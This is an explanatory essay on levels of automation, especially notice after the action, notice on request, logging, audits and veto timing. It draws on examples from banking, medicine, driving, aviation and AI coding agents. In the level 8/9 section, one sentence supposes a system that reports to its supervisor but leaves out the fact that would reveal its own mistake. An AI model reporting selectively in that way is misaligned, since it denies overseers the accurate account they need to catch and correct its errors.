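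R is zero for an irreversible action. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, the notice may help the bank warn people and prevent a repeat, but the bank cannot get the list back. A timely veto would have prevented the whole loss. Where I and D are small, notice has an advantage over a veto, because a late response is still worth something. An analyst in a half-hour meeting would miss a ten-minute veto window, but she can still release a blocked payment afterwards, when the delay has cost less than a euro.

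### How errors accumulate

Wrong decisions remain in force until someone corrects them, so they pile up in proportion to the delay:

wrong decisions in force = decisions per day × error rate × days until correction

If a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and 1% are wrong, it makes 20 errors a day. If its supervisor acts on notices after three days, 60 errors are in force by the end of the third day. From then on, the supervisor corrects the 20 oldest errors each day while 20 new ones arrive, so the total stays at about 60, as Little's law in queueing theory predicts. If each error costs 40 euros a day, those 60 cost 2,400 euros a day.

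Halving either the error rate or the delay before correction would reduce the average number of errors in force from 60 to 30. If the supervisor corrected each error within an hour, the average would fall below one, although the system would be no more accurate.

This assumes that she finds every error. If she overlooks one in ten, two more errors each day stay in force permanently. About 54 others are waiting for correction at any time. The overlooked errors outnumber these within a month, reach 730 after a year, and keep increasing.

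A three-day delay also takes more staff than it may seem. At two minutes each, 2,000 notices take 67 hours to read, more than eight analysts can do in an eight-hour day. One analyst can read 240 notices a day, or 12%. If wrong blocks look like correct ones, she finds two or three of the day's 20 errors, and the rest stand until a customer complains.

### What a notice must contain

A notice that reads "Payment blocked" satisfies the definition of level 7 but is almost useless, because to correct an action the supervisor needs to know what the system did, to whom, why, how to reverse it, and by when. A usable notice might read: "Blocked 900 euros from customer 4417 to a new payee at 09:12 because the payee's account is six days old. Release before 17:00 for payment today."

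A notice that states what was done and to whom lets the supervisor find the case and identifies the affected person, who may have a separate legal right to be told. Including the reason lets her judge the case, but it can also mislead her. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer from an agent often explained that its process had seemed reasonable. They then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A better-written notice therefore may not lead to a better check, although each of the three studies had only twelve participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

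The instructions for reversal must state what it cannot undo. *Task-State Governance* proposes that the screen for undoing an agent's work should preview what will be restored and mark the effects that will remain. For the bank, the screen might state that releasing the payment will not cancel the landlord's late fee. The supervisor also needs to know whether anyone has changed the same record since the agent acted.

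Designers are most likely to leave the deadline for reversing the action out of the notice, because level 7 has no veto window. But a reversal can still come too late, for example after a saved copy has expired or rent has fallen due. Without deadlines, a supervisor with forty notices can't tell which one to open first.

### Too many, too late or all at once

Much of the evidence on neglected notices comes from medicine, where electronic record systems send test results and other messages to a doctor's inbox. These messages mostly report findings rather than a machine's actions, so they are only an analogy for level 7, but in both cases somebody has to read about something that has already happened and act on it.

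Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, analysed 88 investigations of late diagnoses at the US Department of Veterans Affairs in which information technology played a part. In 34 cases the system had sent a notice and nobody had acted on it properly. Overload contributed to 20 cases, a lack of cover for absent staff to 18, and unclear responsibility to 11. In one case both a family doctor and a specialist received the biopsy results, and neither took appropriate action. Another set of results went to a doctor on maternity leave. In 15 cases the system never generated the notice, which would breach the level 7 requirement that the system "necessarily" inform the human. The median delay, where the investigators could calculate it, was six months. The study covered only cases that had gone wrong, so it shows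 ways in which notices fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Other studies suggest that the problem is common. *The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction* summarizes a 2013 survey of nearly 2,600 primary care providers, in which 70% received more alerts than they could manage and about 30% said they had missed results in a way that delayed care. One doctor in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reported 60 to 70 alerts a day at two to three minutes each, or between 2 and 3.5 hours a day.

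Bundling notices into a daily summary may reduce interruptions. Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger (2022), in *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, found that staff at a Dutch financial company were interrupted less when they handled email only at set times. They measured interruptions and well-being, but not whether people caught mistakes. A daily summary also delays each notice by twelve hours on average if errors occur evenly around the clock, which adds ten wrong decisions to the 60 in force in the example above. People may rush through a bundle, too. One clinician in Powell and colleagues' cases processed several results at once, missed a positive stool test, and so failed to order a colonoscopy.

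It seems better to bundle the notices that can wait and send the urgent ones separately, checking that someone has read them. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* reports that at one Australian emergency department, only 70.6% of 1,654 radiology reports had a documented acknowledgement before the hospital introduced an electronic system for recording it. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which each overdue follow-up prompted an email, then a phone call to the clinician, and then a notice to the clinical director. Patients got more timely follow-up, but the later steps were needed because so many clinicians failed to respond to the first ones. A bank could similarly escalate any notice that is still unopened an hour before its deadline.

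### Undo Send and the overnight agent

Gmail's "Undo Send" button works as a veto, although it looks like a reversal. Introducing it in *New in Labs*, Leggett (2009) warned that it "can't pull back an email that's already gone". Gmail holds the message for five seconds, and clicking "Undo" in that time stops it from leaving. If the user does nothing, or the browser crashes, the message goes out. Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, reports that users can now extend the delay to 30 seconds and shows that the notification reads "Message sent" while the message is still waiting.

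The sender has made the decision here, so the program only carries it out. If an AI agent wrote the email and the agent's owner saw the same button, the arrangement would be level 6 with very little time to veto. Five seconds can be enough for a person who has just written a message and remembers the missing attachment, but a supervisor would have to read the message first.

Recalling an email after delivery is closer to a true reversal. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) describes a function that deletes a message from recipients' mailboxes, even if they have read it. It succeeded more than 90% of the time among Microsoft employees, compared with 40% for the older version. It does not work outside the sender's organization or on copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand. Deleting the message also does not undo what a recipient has learned from it, such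 as the news of her own dismissal.

Coding agents raise a different difficulty, because one job can sit at two levels. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to shared code. The agent edited files and ran experiments without asking him, and he learned the results in the morning, so for that work it acted first and informed him afterwards. But a pull request normally changes the shared code only when someone merges it, so the merge is at level 5.

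Keeping the edits separate from the shared code until the merge confines any damage, which makes level 7 reasonable for the editing. The engineer can reject all three requests and lose only the computing time and the night. If his company automatically merged changes that passed their tests, the merge would also move to level 7, and he would have to repair any faults in the shared code after colleagues had started to build on it.

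Rejecting a pull request also doesn't undo anything else the agent did overnight, such as sending a message or deleting a file on a server. The engineers in Vorwerck's article seem to decide what to check beforehand on this basis. The one at Nuro lets the agent write code unattended but checks its comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let the agent send emails or chat messages without approval, and an engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each step by hand when the agent works on live systems.

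## Informing only when asked

At level 8, the system acts and reports what it did only if someone asks. It records its blocks only in a log, so the bank's analyst can't tell from an empty inbox whether it has blocked anything.

At level 9, as at level 8, the supervisor may hear nothing. A level 8 system must report if she asks, whereas a level 9 system reports only if it decides to. Versions of the scale differ on what the computer decides. In slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, the level 9 computer chooses what information the human should receive, and only the level 10 computer also chooses whether the human receives any. On that reading, a level 9 system might always report but leave out the fact that would reveal a mistake.

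A single product can mix the two levels. Suppose the fraud system logs every block and emails the analyst about those it rates as doubtful. The log is level 8 and the emails are level 9. She is better off than with the emails alone, because she can look up the other blocks. But if the emails arrive steadily, she may assume she has seen everything important and never open the log.

### Accountability without control

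The usual argument for level 8 is that it preserves accountability despite giving up control. The analyst will often learn of an action too late to reverse it, but the bank can still establish what happened, explain it to the customer, pay compensation and fix the system, which may be enough for some work.

The argument assumes that a record of the action exists and is complete, that someone asks for it and can understand the answer, and that someone acts on the answer. All five conditions must hold for the same decision. If the analyst never opens the log, she knows as little about the system's actions as she would at level 10.

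### Records and who holds them

Crash investigators depend on information that automated cars provide only on request. A modern car can store what its cameras detected and what its software planned, but usually nobody looks at this data until something goes wrong. In the spring of 2018, the US still had no standard for what automated vehicles must record. Fortune (2018) reported that the road safety regulator was developing one with industry groups and relying on voluntary guidance in the meantime. Federal crash investigators depended on Uber for data on how its self-driving car had been operating when it killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona.

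Even when a record exists, the people who ask for it may not get it. In April 2019 a Tesla hit a couple beside their parked truck in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, and had looked away to pick up a phone. He was supposed to be supervising, so the driving itself was not at level 8, but outsiders had to ask Tesla to learn what the software had detected.

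*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, Washington Post, August 2025) traces what happened to that data. The car uploaded it to Tesla's servers right after the crash, received a confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The victims' lawyers tried for years to get the data from Tesla, which said it did not have it. In 2024 they recovered the computers from the police, and a hacker working for them found the key data within minutes, along with the confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, and its lawyer called the company "clumsy". The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she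 ordered it to pay what the lawyers had spent retrieving it.

People asked repeatedly for a record that existed, but did not get it for more than five years. Level 8 is defined as the computer answering the question, but in practice a company usually answers, and the answer may embarrass that company. If the company can choose what to hand over, the person asking is closer to level 9, except that the company decides instead of the computer. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

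### What a log has to contain

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. These include credit scoring but not fraud detection, so the bank's fraud system would probably not be covered. According to *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, track its performance once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. *Article 21*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition, adds that providers, the companies that supply such systems, must give an authority access to the logs "upon a reasoned request". The Act therefore requires a form of notice on request, but these duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

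The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the logging must suit the system's purpose, so the provider decides much of what to record. A credit-scoring log that held only the time, the customer number and the score might look adequate, but nobody could use it to find out why a score was low.

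*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that current logs are insufficient for a different reason. Logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, errors and software versions, but many serious failures come from confusion over which person or system was supposed to do what. A log might show that a loan officer's account opened a case at 14:02 and closed it at 14:03, but not whether she thought checking it was her job. The paper contends that logs without such information fall short of Article 12. The Article's text does not clearly go that far, since it requires the names of the people who checked a result only for biometric identification, but the information would still be useful to an investigator.

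A record can also expire before anyone needs it. Providers of high-risk systems and the organizations that use them must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu and the European Commission's *Article 26*. The median delay in the late diagnoses that Powell and colleagues could date was also six months. In the Tesla case, the lawyers recovered the data five and a half years after the crash. An organization that kept its logs for only the minimum period could comply with the Act and still have no logs by the time someone asked for them.

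### Asking without a suspicion

At level 8 people have to ask for information, which works only if someone knows there is something to ask about. The law provides some of this knowledge. Organizations that use a high-risk system from the Act's main list to make or support decisions about people must tell those people so, and EU data protection law separately requires companies to disclose that they make certain automated decisions. A customer who has read such a notice knows that a system exists, but not that it has made a mistake about her. An authority that must make a "reasoned request" faces a similar difficulty, because it can give reasons much more easily after an accident than before anyone has noticed a fault.

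Auditing by sample gets around this. The auditor picks decisions at random and checks them without suspecting any of them in particular. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, a decision picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n such decisions are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

chance that the sample contains at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 299. These figures assume that the sample is small compared with the total number of decisions. For low error rates, the sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the error rate, so a system that is wrong once in a thousand decisions requires a sample of about 3,000.

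The auditor must also recognize the error when she sees it. If she recognizes a share r of the errors she sees, p × r replaces p in the formula. The table shows the effect when 1% of decisions are wrong.

| Errors the auditor recognizes | Chance that she finds one in 100 decisions | Decisions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 299 |
| Half | 39% | 598 |
| One in five | 18% | 1,497 |

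Some errors leave no trace in the log. If the system blocked a payment because it took the payee's account to be six days old when it was really six years old, the entry looks sound. For such errors r is zero, and no sample is large enough to find them. The auditor has to compare the log with something outside it, for instance by telephoning some of the customers. An auditor also can't find the frauds that the system let through if the log lists only blocked payments.

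At two minutes a case, an auditor can check a sample of 299 cases in about ten hours. If the bank's system makes 60,000 decisions a month, reading them all would take 2,000 hours. But the sample is mainly useful to the bank for judging the system and does little for individual customers. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the month includes 600 errors, and the auditor can expect to see about three of them. A sample without errors would suggest an error rate below 1%, since a higher rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. But a rate just below 1% still means hundreds of wrong decisions a month.

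A random sample is also bad at finding errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose 60 of the 60,000 decisions concern customers who have recently changed their names, and half of those are wrong. A sample of 299 has only a 14% chance of including any of these 30 errors. Ten decisions drawn from the group itself would almost certainly include one, but the auditor would have to think of checking name changes. A sensible audit therefore combines a random sample with smaller ones from groups where someone has reason to expect errors.

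### An answer that a person can understand

People affected by an automated decision can also ask about it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least where no human takes part and the decision affects them significantly. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what companies have to provide.

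A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information made her credit standing look very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The answer was easy to read but apparently did not describe the decision she had asked about.

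The Court held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used, even if the system is complex. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could meet that standard by telling a customer that it would have let the payment through if the payee's account had been more than thirty days old.

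An explanation that short is hard to check. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether the agency's account was accurate. The Court instead required a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

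This division of labour seems reasonable, since few customers could learn much from a scoring formula. But customers may then have to rely on an official to find out whether the explanation is true.

### Acting on the answer

The Court held that the explanation is meant to let the person express her view of the decision and contest it. An Austrian court had found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly. The agency supplied nothing more, and when CK applied to have the ruling enforced, the Vienna city authorities refused because they considered the earlier information sufficient. The Court gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian ruling. Hardly anyone would pursue a 10-euro phone contract for that long, so the number of people who win such cases is a poor guide to the number of wrong decisions.

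People may also disagree about what a record means. The Tesla data included the detection of a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead of the car. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, while the victims' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. The jury found Tesla 33% liable, with damages of $243 million. Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported in November that the company was asking an appeals court to overturn the verdict. The case established who should pay, but years too late to prevent the crash.

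A log is more useful when an error found in one answer leads to a search for similar errors. If the bank's auditor finds three wrong blocks and all three involve customers who changed their names, she can search the log for every other block with that feature and have the payments released, correcting perhaps thirty decisions instead of three. This works only if the log records the reason for each block in searchable form and the bank has assigned someone to follow up on audit findings. Otherwise the fraud department may never read the auditor's report, and no one is held accountable.

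### Where notice on request is reasonable

Notice on request suits actions that are numerous, minor and reversible. The reason is that reading notices costs money, and for such actions it costs more than it saves. Sending every notice to a supervisor, as at level 7, is worthwhile if

error rate × share of errors she finds × saving per corrected error > cost of reading one notice

If the analyst's time costs 30 euros an hour, reading a two-minute notice costs one euro. On the earlier figures, releasing a wrongly blocked rent payment after three days saves 360 euros. If 1% of blocks are wrong and she finds 80% of those errors, each notice saves 2.88 euros on average, so the bank should notify her of every block rather than only log it. If the system also sorts customers' payments into categories such as groceries and travel, notices about the sorting aren't worth her time, because a wrong category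 causes a few cents' worth of annoyance and takes one click to correct. A log with an occasional sample is enough. The same goes for most of the files an AI agent opens during a job, provided that opening them changes nothing and the contents are not confidential.

An action that is minor for each person can still be serious in total. If a billing system overcharges a million customers by ten cents each, the company wrongly collects 100,000 euros, and hardly any customer has enough at stake to ask about it. For actions like these, the random sample is the main protection, so the company has to schedule it instead of waiting for complaints.

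Notice on request is a bad choice for irreversible or harmful actions, because a record can help settle who was at fault but cannot limit the damage. It is also a bad choice when the people affected cannot tell that anything has happened to them. CK knew that the phone company had turned her down. But if a bank's system never offers a customer the cheaper loan, the customer has no refusal to ask about, and the bank is unlikely to receive a complaint that would lead anyone to check the log.

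## Whether the levels form a single order

The levels are numbered as if each step up the scale left the supervisor with less control. In 1997 Toshiyuki Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray complicated this ordering by arguing that a level was missing between 6 and 7. At their level 6.5, the computer announces an action and then immediately carries it out. The supervisor learns of the action sooner than at level 7 but has no time to veto it.

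### The case for level 6.5

Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, give two reasons for the extra level. Some emergency actions are too urgent for a veto, and people who learn of an automatic action only afterwards may be badly surprised.

Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), illustrates the problem of urgency. If an Airbus A350 suddenly loses cabin pressure, the computer warns the pilots and counts down from ten. If they haven't cancelled the warning or taken manual control by zero, it steers to one side of the route, to keep clear of aircraft below, and begins an emergency descent. This is level 6, and it works because there is time for a ten-second delay. There isn't time when a Japanese train is about to run past a stop signal, so its protection system sounds a warning and applies the emergency brake at the same moment. Inagaki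 puts that system at level 6.5, along with car systems that correct a skid or a drift out of the lane.

Level 7 would be just as fast, but it carries a greater risk of automation surprise, in which the system does something its supervisor did not expect or cannot explain. According to Inagaki, people in this position typically ask what the automation is doing, why it did that and what it will do next. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) names three causes. People may use the automation differently from how its designers assumed, they may not understand the purpose of its actions, or their assessment of the situation may differ from the automation's.

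Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes a fatal test flight of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in 1994. The pilots switched on the autopilot six seconds after take-off, with a target height of 2,000 feet. The aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute on two engines, and the autopilot calculated its levelling-off on that basis. Two seconds later the crew cut the left engine to idle to simulate a failure. At the same time the autopilot changed mode to begin levelling off, which the pilots did not notice. On one engine the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet a minute, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to reach the calculated rate. The pilots saw that something was wrong but could not work out what the autopilot was doing. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose was 31.6 degrees up and it was too late to recover. A clear announcement of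 the mode change might have helped the pilots if they had taken it in.

### What two seconds cost

Inagaki and colleagues compared levels 4, 6 and 6.5 in a computer simulation of a car that automatically follows another. Both cars are travelling at 100 km/h when the one ahead brakes at 0.4 g, or four tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. The following car's ordinary automatic brake reaches only 0.2 g, and after one second the system detects that this is not enough. At level 4 it alerts the driver to brake. At level 6 it gives the same alert and, if the driver has not braked within two seconds, brakes at 0.4 g itself. At level 6.5 it gives the alert and brakes at 0.4 g immediately.

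The simulated drivers become less alert as the automation keeps working. In one set of runs, ten smooth slowdowns in a row lower a driver's alertness by one step, and a slowdown that brings the cars alarmingly close raises it again. An alert driver brakes about 1.5 seconds after the warning, and a very relaxed one after about three seconds. The least alert drivers do not react at all, and a few drivers panic. The table shows the collisions in 5,000 runs when one in ten earlier slowdowns had been alarming.

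| Level | Collisions with an 80-metre gap | Collisions with a 50-metre gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,280 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The braking rates explain why level 6 fails at the shorter distance. If the driver does nothing, a car that immediately brakes hard uses up about 27 metres of the gap before both cars have stopped. Waiting two seconds raises this to about 51 metres, slightly more than the 50-metre gap. Waiting one second would use up about 40 metres and avoid the crash, but even the quickest drivers in the simulation took more than a second to brake, so they could not have responded in time.

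The 1,280 collisions at level 6 equal the number of drivers who had stopped responding (1,218) or panicked (62). For those drivers, the two seconds only added delay, because they were never going to use the time.

The simulation makes the strongest available case for level 6.5, but every run contains a real emergency, so the results leave out the harm from braking hard for a harmless shadow with a lorry close behind. Inagaki and colleagues also left out level 7 because it would brake as fast as level 6.5, so the simulation does not measure how many surprises the announcement prevents, which was half the reason for adding level 6.5. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) point out in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* that it is not obvious that people will accept automation that takes authority from them when time is short.

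In the same simulation, the order of the levels can depend on how soon drivers relax. If they relax only after twenty smooth slowdowns, level 4 produces 19 collisions at 50 metres instead of 1,478, and level 6, which brakes automatically, produces seven. But drivers who know that the car will brake for them might well relax sooner than drivers who know it won't. If they relax twice as fast, level 6 produces 1,280 collisions, while level 4 still produces 19. Nobody measured how much sooner real drivers relax when the car will brake for them, so the comparison shows only what could happen.

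Inagaki and colleagues measured reliance on a warning in a driving simulator with twenty students. Without any warnings, the students took 1.62 seconds on average to brake when the car ahead slowed sharply. After a series of trials with correct warnings, they took 1.29 seconds. When the warning then failed to come, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than before they had any warnings. The students decided when to brake throughout, so the scale would show no loss of control, even though they had become slower to brake when the warning failed.

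### Handing back the steering

In the braking example the computer takes over from the driver. The levels look different when it wants to give control back. Suppose a lane-keeping system concludes that the driver is no longer steering actively and should do so. Inagaki matches the possible messages to levels:

| Level | What the driver hears |
|---|---|
| 4 | "You seem to be bored." |
| 5 | "Shall I let you drive yourself?" |
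| 6 | "I will hand over control to you in a few seconds." |
| 7 | "I have just handed over control to you." |
| 8 or higher | Nothing |

He learned how this can go wrong on an expressway near Tokyo, while playing a tense driver who grips the wheel tightly. The car gave a voice message that he did not quite catch. Some time later he came to a gentle curve and expected the car to steer, but it went straight on across the lane boundary. Based on the forces on the steering wheel, the computer had classified him as not actively driving and returned the steering to him. Inagaki and colleagues classify the message he missed as level 6. An advance announcement therefore does not rule out an automation surprise, since the driver may not hear or understand it.

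The same problem arises in Inagaki (2017), in *Automated Driving*, when a self-driving car reaches the limits of what it can handle and asks the driver to take over. At level 5 the car keeps control until it has confirmed that he is driving, and if he does not respond it can bring itself to a safe state, such as a stop. At level 6 he has ten seconds to veto the handover. If he does, the car goes to the safe state, but if he says nothing it switches itself off and nobody is driving. At level 6.5 the car announces that it is about to switch off, and at level 7 that it has just done so.

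For switching off the automation, Inagaki ranks level 5 as the least risky, followed by level 6, then a ten-second warning without a veto, with levels 6.5 and 7 riskier still. The ranking comes from reasoning about what happens if the driver does not respond, not from an experiment, but the reasoning is hard to fault. For braking, level 6.5 was instead safer than level 6. The order differs because braking is usually safe when the driver is inattentive, whereas switching off the automation is dangerous.

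Inagaki's *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving* (2016) accordingly proposes that a car nearing its limits announce an emergency mode, enter it immediately and bring itself to the safe state, without asking the driver. This is level 6.5 again, but here the action does no harm if the driver is asleep.

The phrase "less human control" is also ambiguous when the decision is whether to hand the steering back to the driver, because a higher level can give him less control over the handover but more control of the car. At level 7 he has no say in when he gets the wheel back, but he then does all the steering. At level 5 he can leave the steering to the car by saying nothing.

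### When a higher number leaves more control

If everything else stays the same, some of the steps run in order, though others are less clear. A supervisor at level 6 can do whatever she could do at level 6.5, and can also stop the action beforehand. A supervisor at level 7 receives every report she could have asked for at level 8.

Levels 5 and 6 both give the bank's analyst the outcome she wants if she answers in time. Suppose she is away while the system proposes twenty blocks, and she would have agreed to nineteen of them. She gets the outcome she wanted in only one case at level 5, where nothing happens without her approval, but in nineteen at level 6, where the system acts unless she vetoes. If she would have agreed to only one block, the numbers are reversed. Level 5 protects her better against unwanted actions, which is often the right priority, but it doesn't give her more control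 in every sense.

Levels 8 and 9 are also hard to rank. If the analyst doesn't regularly open the log, she may be better informed at level 9, where the computer might send her the doubtful cases.

In practice, systems at different levels usually differ in other ways too, and those differences can matter more than the level. For example, an analyst who needs two minutes to review a case cannot use a two-second veto on a block (level 6). If the system instead blocks the payment immediately and tells her at once (level 7), she can review the case and release the payment before it would have left the queue anyway, so level 7 gives her more control.

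The system that pulls combat aircraft up before they hit the ground is also hard to place on the scale. Different sources put it at level 6 or level 7, and Inagaki also counts it as level 4 as long as the pilot responds to the warning himself. In the F-16, the system acts by itself, but the pilot can override it. An override during the manoeuvre comes too late to be a veto and too early to be a correction after the fact, and none of the ten levels includes it. The most accurate description is therefore level 6 or 6.5 plus an override, with the level depending on whether the warning leaves the pilot time to respond.

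### Three questions on one scale

The middle of the scale is easier to understand as the answers to three separate questions: what happens if the supervisor says nothing, when she learns of the action, and whether she has to ask to be told.

| Level | If the supervisor says nothing | When she is told | Who starts the telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No action | Before the action | The system, always |
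| 6 | The action goes ahead after the veto window | Before the action, with time to stop it | The system, always |
| 6.5 | The action goes ahead immediately | As the action begins | The system, always |
| 7 | The action goes ahead immediately | After the action | The system, always |
| 8 | The action goes ahead immediately | After the action, if she asks | The supervisor |
| 9 | The action goes ahead immediately | After the action, if at all | The system, if it decides to |

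From level 5 to level 6, the operator's silence changes from blocking an action to allowing it. From level 6 to level 7, the main change is that she learns of the action later, too late to stop it. From level 7 to level 9, only the reporting changes. One part of the scale therefore measures her power to prevent an action, and another measures her access to information. The steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are each one level, but they are not equal in any common unit.

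From level 6.5 upwards the action goes ahead whether the supervisor objects or not, so her silence can't reasonably count as agreement.

Separating the questions shows that some arrangements match no level on the scale. A bank could list its planned blocks on a page where the analyst can cancel any of them during the next hour, without notifying her. She has a veto, as at level 6, but has to check the page herself, as at level 8. The ten-second warning before a self-driving car switches off does not fit any level well either, because it gives the driver time but no power to refuse. Inagaki labelled such a message level 6 in 2016. In 2017 he treated it as separate from level 6, which in his version included an explicit veto.

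Real machines do not always fit the times in the table. On the Boeing 777, if one engine loses power during take-off, a computer moves the rudder to keep the aircraft straight. The rudder pedals move too, so the pilots can feel what the computer is doing. Inagaki calls this level 7, although the pilots learn of the action while it is happening.

### Criticism of the levels

In 2012, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, objected to using levels of autonomy as the scientific basis for a development plan. In a passage quoted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, it called the idea attractive but "unproductive". The Board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, to challenge what they saw as widespread misconceptions about such systems.

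Johnson and colleagues object to how designers use levels to divide up work. They write that approaches as different as supervisory control and adaptive automation all rely on levels to judge the machine's performance and to decide which tasks it should do. They propose to start instead from interdependence, or how the person and the machine rely on each other. For the bank, that would mean working out two things that level 6 does not specify: what the analyst needs from the system to judge a block, and what the system needs from her to register that she has judged it.

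Shneiderman instead proposes a chart with separate axes for human control and computer automation, so a design can score high on both. Airbags and anti-lock brakes have high automation and low human control because there is no time for a person to intervene, while playing the piano is the reverse. He places the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX in a danger zone of excessive automation. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it.

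The two axes show how the bank could automate more of its checks and also give the analyst better ways to delay or reverse them. But a position on the chart shows even less than a level number does about what happens when she is away from her desk. Two systems could rate equally on "human control" even if one blocks payments when she doesn't respond and the other releases them.

Several airlines that had written levels of automation into their policies as a strict hierarchy concluded that this assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes this finding from a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations, and there is often no sensible way to rank one combination above another.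 These airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Oil drillers had a similar experience. At a workshop in 2014, the chief software architect of a drilling company's production group asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

### What the scale is still good for

David Kaber, an engineer who had developed a scale with Mica Endsley, defended the use of levels in 2018. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he conceded that experiments on levels often produce conflicting results, but considered the models handy and the best that researchers could offer designers. He thought it unwise to discard them without a replacement and wanted finer-grained models supported by better data. He also pointed to the car industry, which had adopted levels of its own.

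Jamieson and Skraaning reply that seven decades of work on dividing tasks between people and machines have not produced reliable predictions, and they doubt that more detail will help. Much of the dispute is about a 2014 review of 18 experiments, in which Onnasch and colleagues found that the degree of automation did predict how people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the only four of those experiments that used participants other than students, and added their own study with licensed nuclear operators. Routine performance improved with more automation in one of the five studies, worsened in another, and showed no consistent relation in the other three.

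Five studies with different tasks are too few to prove that levels never predict performance in skilled work, but they make it unwise to choose a level for a control room based on experiments with students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may still support useful predictions for simple tasks.

Most of this criticism concerns using the scale to predict performance or choose a design. Sheridan never offered it as a design formula, and in 2000 he remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". "Level 6" is still useful shorthand for a single decision in which the action goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. But the number is misleading as a score, because a move from 7 to 6 does not necessarily give people more control.

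### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The levels form a single order, from the user who directs the work to the user who watches it. Each is named for what the user does, whereas most levels of the Sheridan-Verplank scale describe what the computer does.

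Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe a single decision, while a role on the other scale can cover a whole job in which an agent takes hundreds of steps. The agent may do a great deal of work between requests for approval, which helps to explain why the approver comes fourth out of five roles, near the autonomous end, although approval is only halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

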